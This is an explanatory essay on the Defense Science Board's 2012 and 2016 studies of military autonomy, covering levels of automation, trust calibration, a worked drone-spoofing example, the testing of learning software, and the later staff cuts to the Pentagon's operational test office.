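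Levels then help designers only if they predict how people will perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a simulated control task that gave mixed support for this. People did best when the computer carried out the actions, but only in normal conditions. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Designers can use that finding, which came from comparing levels.

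The same experiment also challenges the idea of levels as a ladder. When people and the computer generated options together, they performed significantly worse than either did alone, so an intermediate level can evidently be worse than the levels directly above and below it.

David Kaber reopened the question in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his article acknowledged complaints that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question. He wanted to repair the levels, and in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) he wrote that designers needed detailed accounts of how people respond at each one. By his summary, Endsley held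 that levels are useful but that designers also need a broader model.

Wickens also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that adjusting the underlying model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning were much more critical in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubted that existing data on human performance could support design decisions in complex workplaces, and asked why their field was so attached to a model "of questionable predictive value".

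Another contributor, John Lee, came closest to the task force's view when he suggested that looking at a system from several perspectives might work better than refining the question of "who does what". EE World reported that Sheridan thought a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that design would remain largely a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. His doubt applies to the task force's framework as much as to his own scale, since neither gives designers a way to decide how to divide the work.

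By then the car industry had adopted its own levels. SAE, the engineering society that writes many of the industry's standards, had defined five, and American road-safety regulators adopted them too. At level three the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. Kaber argued that people at this level should do more of the navigating and monitoring than the SAE definition gave them. Drivers who have been watching the road are better able to take over, but the level number does not show whether they have been watching.

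## Trust, testing and faster adoption under David and Nielsen

Murphy and Shields wrote in their 2012 memo that operators didn't trust unmanned systems to work as intended, and that this was holding autonomy back. In 2016, the group led by David and Nielsen made trust its central subject. It wanted people to trust each machine only as much as was warranted, whereas the 2012 task force had mainly wanted them to trust machines more.

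### The 2012 advice on tests and training

The Defense Science Board task force traced much of the distrust to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The services had rushed prototypes to the front, where troops often learned to use them in combat. No autonomous unmanned system had formally completed operational testing, the Pentagon's check under realistic conditions, before deployment.

Members of the task force doubted that the usual tests would have worked anyway. Testers normally repeat a fixed procedure, measure the response and compare it with a written specification. A drone that finds its own way around a storm may take a different route each time, and every route may be acceptable. Such a drone could also break the safety rules on Pentagon ranges, which kept aircraft to scripted paths. When an aircraft strayed, staff often aborted the test and in many cases damaged or destroyed the aircraft.

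The task force asked for research into better simulations, test cases for software with unpredictable responses, and displays that make the reasons for a machine's decisions clearer. It also wanted a way to measure operators' trust. Testers would need models that predict what a machine will do and state how uncertain the prediction is. The task force's example was IBM's Watson, which attached a level of confidence to its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

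The task force also called for training techniques that "explicitly build trust". Before a machine was ready, crews could practice with a stand-in that a person controlled. The task force also expected trust to save money. If crews trusted a drone to monitor its own engine, the services would no longer need people to watch the engine data as a backup.

Training to raise trust helps only when trust is too low. The task force itself linked platforms with more autonomy to friendly-fire deaths, citing research on the Patriot air-defense missile. Crews of such weapons also have to learn when to doubt them.

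### Trust and trustworthiness

The 2016 Defense Science Board study addressed this problem by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness, the degree to which a system actually performs competently, reliably and within its limits. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. The study group warned that people will misuse a system if they trust it too much or too little.

Designers first establish a system's trustworthiness by building and checking it for its intended missions. But they can't foresee all the conditions it will meet. The study group therefore wanted people, or other machines, to be able to tell whether a system in use was still within its "envelope of competence", and to act if it was not. A drone may be trustworthy in clear air and much less so once ice forms on its wings. An operator who has no way of knowing about the ice will trust the drone as much as before.

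Most commercial systems are easier to trust because they do safe, repetitive work in places where no one is trying to defeat them. A military system may face an enemy who wants to deceive it or turn it against its own side. The study group also thought that commanders, testers, lawmakers and the public had to trust a system, as well as its operator.

### Six barriers to trust

The study group identified six things that can undermine trust even in a carefully built system. One is that machines sense and reason differently from people. A drone with an infrared camera may reach a different conclusion about a truck than an operator watching ordinary video. Another is that a machine may not detect problems with its own condition or surroundings, such as a low battery or a jammed radio.

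People and machines may also have different goals. The group pointed to airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was issuing commands to abandon the landing. Clumsy interfaces are another barrier because pointing and clicking can be too slow in an emergency. Machine learning is also a barrier because it changes what a machine can do after people have become used to it.

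The remaining barrier is a lack of four qualities:

| Quality | What it means |
|---|---|
| Observability | Teammates can get the information they need about what the machine is doing now |
| Predictability | They have enough advance signs to anticipate what it will do next |
| Directability | They can correct or stop it in time |
| Auditability | It keeps an unalterable, understandable record of the reasons for its actions |

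For the first three, the study group cited a 2014 paper by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and others. Bradshaw, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was a member of the study. The trust chapter also cites two other papers he co-wrote, including "Trust in Automation", but nothing by David or Nielsen.

### A drone that receives false satellite signals

The study group said a machine should be able to notice when its satellite navigation is being spoofed. A spoofer transmits fake satellite signals so that a receiver miscalculates its position. Suppose a drone is flying north along a border, and false signals move its apparent position west by two meters every second. The autopilot steers east to compensate. After ten minutes the drone is 1,200 meters east of its route, but the operator's map shows it on course.

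For observability, the drone has to report, in addition to the map, how far its satellite position differs from an independent estimate, such as one from its motion sensors, because the map shows the false position. For predictability, the operator needs to know in advance what the drone will do when the difference becomes too large. For example, it might stop using the satellites and circle for two minutes while it waits for instructions.

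Directability requires a working link and a command that doesn't depend on satellites, such as an order to fly west by compass. A drone ordered to return home may fly to the wrong place if it still accepts the false signals. The study group warned that an enemy could exploit return-to-base modes, which the 2012 task force had wanted the Pentagon to use more.

To be auditable, the drone must store its sensor readings, the position it calculated and its reasons for each turn, so that investigators can work out whether it was attacked or had a faulty receiver.

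None of this helps if the satellite signal is wrong and the drone has no other source to check it against, because the drone will display and record the wrong position. The study group therefore also recommended redundancy, self-monitoring and "reality checks" on sensor data.

The study group's four qualities don't settle how sensitive the drone's alarm should be, so designers still have to decide. If the independent estimate is accurate, an alarm set at 50 meters will sound after 25 seconds, and one set at 500 meters after more than four minutes. But motion sensors drift, so the lower setting will cause more false alarms, and operators may learn to ignore them.

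### Systems that outgrow their tests

Simulation lets testers try far more situations than they could in the field. The Defense Science Board study group proposed running thousands of simulated cases, then using real trials to check the simulation at the extremes.

If a system fails in one mission out of every 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successful missions in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 simulated missions without a failure can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than one in 1,000, but only if the simulated missions resemble the real ones and the software stays the same.

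Software that learns does not meet the second condition. Suppose a drone passes its tests in January and then adjusts how it recognizes trucks during three months over a desert. By April, the January results apply only to an earlier version of its software. The new version may be better, but no one has tested it. An enemy could also make the software worse by staging misleading scenes for it to learn from.

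In its third recommendation, the study group asked the Pentagon's operational test office to work on new ways to test software that learns. It was to do this with the developmental test office, which checks systems while engineers are still building them. The two offices were to borrow from commercial practice and devise methods for cases in which the correct answer changes with experience. Michael Gilmore, who then headed the operational test office, had briefed the group in July 2015.

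The fourth recommendation was to test systems throughout their lives. Testers would start early, use both real and simulated environments, include the jamming and cyberattacks they expected from an enemy, and keep collecting data for later tests. The study group thought that the Pentagon's strict separation of developmental from operational testing conflicted with the best ways of managing the systems' software.

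David and Nielsen's study suggested starting with logistics software, because experts can easily judge whether a delivery plan is good. Users would get a basic version early and new functions in small releases, and they could return to the previous version if a release caused problems. The study also described a second processor on the Navy's Aegis combat system that let operators see the effect of a new function before it went into the main system.

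Alongside the tests, the study group wanted a red team, an independent group that looks for weaknesses as an enemy would, at every stage of development. Red teams make up for a weakness of random simulation, since an enemy doesn't choose situations at random. To encourage better defenses, the study group also proposed a $60 million series of contests in which teams would attack and defend military vehicles' software. Defenders' prizes would be ten times as large as attackers', because attacking is easier.

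To help soldiers work with a machine that keeps changing, the study group suggested showing them a history of its training and experience. They could then judge it much as they judge a new colleague by rank and service record. The group also considered letting a machine use only what it had learned before deployment. That would make testing much easier, because each version would stay fixed, but the machine would adapt more slowly.

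With these recommendations, the group was partly requesting methods that didn't yet exist. It admitted that research was needed on how to test systems that learn, and suggested starting with how people earn trust.

### The case for speed

David and Nielsen's June 2016 memo is mostly about adoption. They mentioned trust in only one sentence, as one of the issues behind the recommendations for wider use. They wrote that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though they conceded this was difficult to quantify. Commercial markets were improving the technology much faster than the Pentagon was, and allies and adversaries could buy it. They wanted the Pentagon to take "immediate action" to use more autonomy and prepare for adversaries' use of it.

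The Defense Science Board report gives examples of how widely available the technology had become. A small drone with autonomous flight control and a thermal sensor cost $400 on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. China was also testing an underwater vehicle that could travel 1,000 kilometers and stay at sea for 30 days.

The co-chairs considered department-wide reforms to be of "far greater importance—and urgency" than any single program. These reforms covered software engineering, testing, cybersecurity, training and the hiring of specialists. The co-chairs did not ask for major new weapons programs, partly because budgets were tight. Ten demonstration projects would show commanders what autonomy could do and let the department try out the reforms.

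Commercial progress is a weaker argument for faster adoption than the memo implies. The study group listed three advantages that companies have over the military. They can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, leave the hard parts of a job to people, and work without an enemy trying to defeat them. A robot that works well in a warehouse may therefore be far from ready for war. Adversaries' access to the technology is a stronger argument, because a cheap drone doesn't need to be very reliable to be dangerous.

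The group also wanted the primary measure of performance to be the time from an idea to its first use in the field. One of its models was the rushed wartime effort to counter roadside bombs. But the 2012 task force had blamed rushed wartime deployment for poor training and skipped tests, which had damaged trust. To address this, the 2016 group wanted developers, testers and users to work in parallel from the start. That could save time without sacrificing tests, but only if the Pentagon had enough testers to take part.

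David and Nielsen attributed nearly all the judgments in their memo to "the study", so the memo gives the group's views and does not separate David's opinions from Nielsen's. Some of the advice fits their careers. The first recommendation, on sound software engineering, is close to the work of Nielsen's institute, and a proposed tool for analyzing seized media would be useful to intelligence agencies like the one David had served. But this advice could also have come from other members of the group, which included former intelligence officials and people from Google, IBM and Amazon. The report cites no source for its software advice.

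### The press and the question of catastrophe

The Pentagon released the report in August 2016 with a memo from Frank Kendall, who had ordered the study. Inside Defense (2016) began its story with the tipping point and the need for immediate action. *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy* (Selinger, 2016) also began with the call to move faster.

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* (2016) that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures "in any depth". He added that the Board did want people to be able to tell when a system was no longer working reliably.

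The study group cited the risk of "high-regret" outcomes, such as attacks on friendly forces and harm to bystanders, as a reason to use red teams at every stage. It also held that the Pentagon should not deploy a system that it did not trust to avoid them.

The trust chapter doesn't trace a military failure from its cause to its consequences, or estimate how likely or severe one might be. If 500 drones run the same software, for example, they may share a flaw, and one false signal could mislead them all. An operator who can correct a single drone may not have time to correct hundreds. The study group recognized that an enemy might provoke harmful behavior in groups of machines, but left how to test for it to future research. Aftergood's criticism is therefore fair as a judgment of depth, though the group did propose ways to find such failures.

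According to Inside Defense, the Board concluded in the summary of a September 2020 report that the military was laying the groundwork for its own autonomous weapons but not preparing enough for those of other countries. The Board had given the same warning in both earlier studies.

### What became of the testing advice

Almost ten years after the study group asked for earlier and more continuous testing, the Pentagon's general rules still did not consistently require it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2025 that the department's test policies often omitted good practices such as involving testers early. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cited that finding in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They wrote that the Pentagon had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations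 as of 12 August 2026.

The operational test office, which the study group had wanted to lead the work on learning software, also shrank. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop work he considered redundant or not required by law, and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order left it with 30. The military services still run their own tests, which the office oversees. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

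GAO's auditors were more worried. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes but concludes that they reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reported gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The end of a support contract also disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. The 2016 study group had wanted testers to accumulate and reuse such data.

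The Pentagon's faster route for developing weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, has made the staffing problem worse. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on this route in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid some operational tests.

GAO examined weapons in general, so its findings do not show how well the Pentagon tests autonomous ones. But new methods for testing software that learns would add work for an office that already has too few people for its duties.

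The public can also see less of that work. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The 2016 study group had advised the Pentagon to win public confidence by being open about what each autonomous program did to earn trust.
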